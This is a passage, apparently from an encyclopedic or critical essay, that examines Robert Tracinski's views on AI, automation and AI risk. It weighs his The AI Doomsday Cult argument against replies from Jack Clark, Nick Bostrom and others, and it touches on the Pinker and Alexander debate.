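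Tracinski himself concluded that a society gets growth only if it wants growth enough to put it ahead of other things. He stressed that he wasn't predicting collapse. He thought the American economy was doing well but complained that it could be doing much better. In this he was still following "What Went Right?".

### Artificial intelligence

"The Romance of Industry" is also one of the few sources for what Tracinski thinks about artificial intelligence. Andreessen expected intelligent machines to "augment intelligent humans" and so multiply what people could do, and Tracinski said this sounded familiar. He also endorsed the argument that automation would not put people out of work, because human wants have no limit, so there will always be more to produce, and because technology widens the range of things people can usefully do. He agreed with Andreessen that a universal basic income, a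 regular payment from the state to everyone, would turn people into "zoo animals".

This has some historical support. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in a paper on AI and labour, reports that three in five jobs in 2018 were in professions unknown in 1940, though it adds that AI may greatly speed up the change. But the argument has a gap, because even if unlimited wants create unlimited demand for goods and services, employers will hire people to produce them only while people are worth their wages. Economists can answer that people would still have a comparative advantage in the work where machines outperform them by the smallest margin. That makes it likely that people will have work, but does not ensure that it will pay well.

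Tracinski was discussing AI before most of the public had used a chatbot, or soon after. In the Atlas Society's *GALA 2022 Objectivism & Technological Trends Panel* (2023), he joined the philosopher Stephen Hicks to discuss automation, robotics and AI. In February 2023 he spoke with Schofield and Lindeskog (2023) on the podcast episode *Robert Tracinski on Causation, Robots, and AI*. The available sources give only the topics of these two conversations. His fullest argument is in a later newsletter essay, reposted in September 2024.

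In *The AI Doomsday Cult*, Tracinski (2024) traced much of the fear of AI to a mistaken theory of consciousness. Representationalism, as he describes it, treats the mind as a stream of images or data playing on an internal screen. If that were right, a chatbot processing text from the internet might well become conscious and "acquire an independent intelligence". He finds this implausible because he holds that consciousness requires direct, independent contact with the world, which a chatbot lacks.

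The argument conflates consciousness with intelligence. Whether any AI system is conscious remains an open question in late 2026, but results in mathematics have weakened the doubt about intelligence. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI earned gold-medal scores on the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and by late 2026 AI was doing research-level mathematics.

People who worry about AI mostly don't base their case on consciousness. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025) wrote that whether AI systems are sentient is "not load-bearing at all" for him. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in how people see AI, and he wasn't answering Tracinski. He was concerned that these systems show signs of recognising their own situation, and that nobody can fully explain or predict what happens inside them. Such a system could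 do great harm without experiencing anything.

The rest of *The AI Doomsday Cult* is about the people who have this fear. Tracinski criticized effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, as "retreaded utilitarianism". He quoted an article on the subject at length and repeated its charge that the movement had recruited people with talk of global poverty and then steered them towards AI. His main example was Leverage Research, a group that ran psychological experiments on its own members. One former member, Zoe Curzi, described months of terror and lasting trauma. Tracinski blamed altruism itself, which in Rand's view teaches people to submit to others' demands.

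Curzi's allegations are serious, but they concern how one organisation treated its members and have no bearing on what an advanced AI system might do. The fear of AI also extends beyond one movement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, signed a public statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Tracinski also accused the rationalists, a community that overlaps with effective altruism, of trusting long chains of deduction without checking them against reality. His own argument is open to the same charge, because he infers what machines will be able to do from a theory of perception without looking at what they do now.

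He complained more broadly in "The Romance of Industry" that "existential risk" is a slogan that inflates every potential risk into an apocalypse. Some people surely use the phrase that loosely, although he gave no examples. The term properly covers only human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, which excludes most harms that new technologies cause.

The strongest reply to him starts from that narrower sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody gets to learn from the error. This is especially awkward for Tracinski because in *What Went Right?* he described progress as a loop in which people act, learn from the results and start again. Cities could clean up smog after it had made people ill, and nuclear engineers could study their accidents. Anyone who accepts this account has a reason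 to treat the rare mistake that would end the loop differently from other mistakes. It doesn't follow that AI is such a mistake. A critic can still argue that the odds of disaster are tiny, but Tracinski does not make that argument in his remarks about slogans and cults.

No essay by Tracinski on AI from 2025 or 2026 is on file. He spent much of that time on Trump, but his newsletter is large, so he may well have returned to AI, and he may have changed his mind. In November 2026 Pinker, who had been a guest on his podcast, debated extinction with the blogger Scott Alexander, who put the chance that AI would kill everyone at 25 to 30 percent. Pinker dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points", according to Hollis Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a pastiche in which Rand judges the debate. Robbins's Rand objects that the machine "perceives nothing" and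 so cannot form concepts, which is very close to Tracinski's 2024 argument. She also says that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulating. If that is a fair summary, Pinker concedes more to people worried about AI than Tracinski did.
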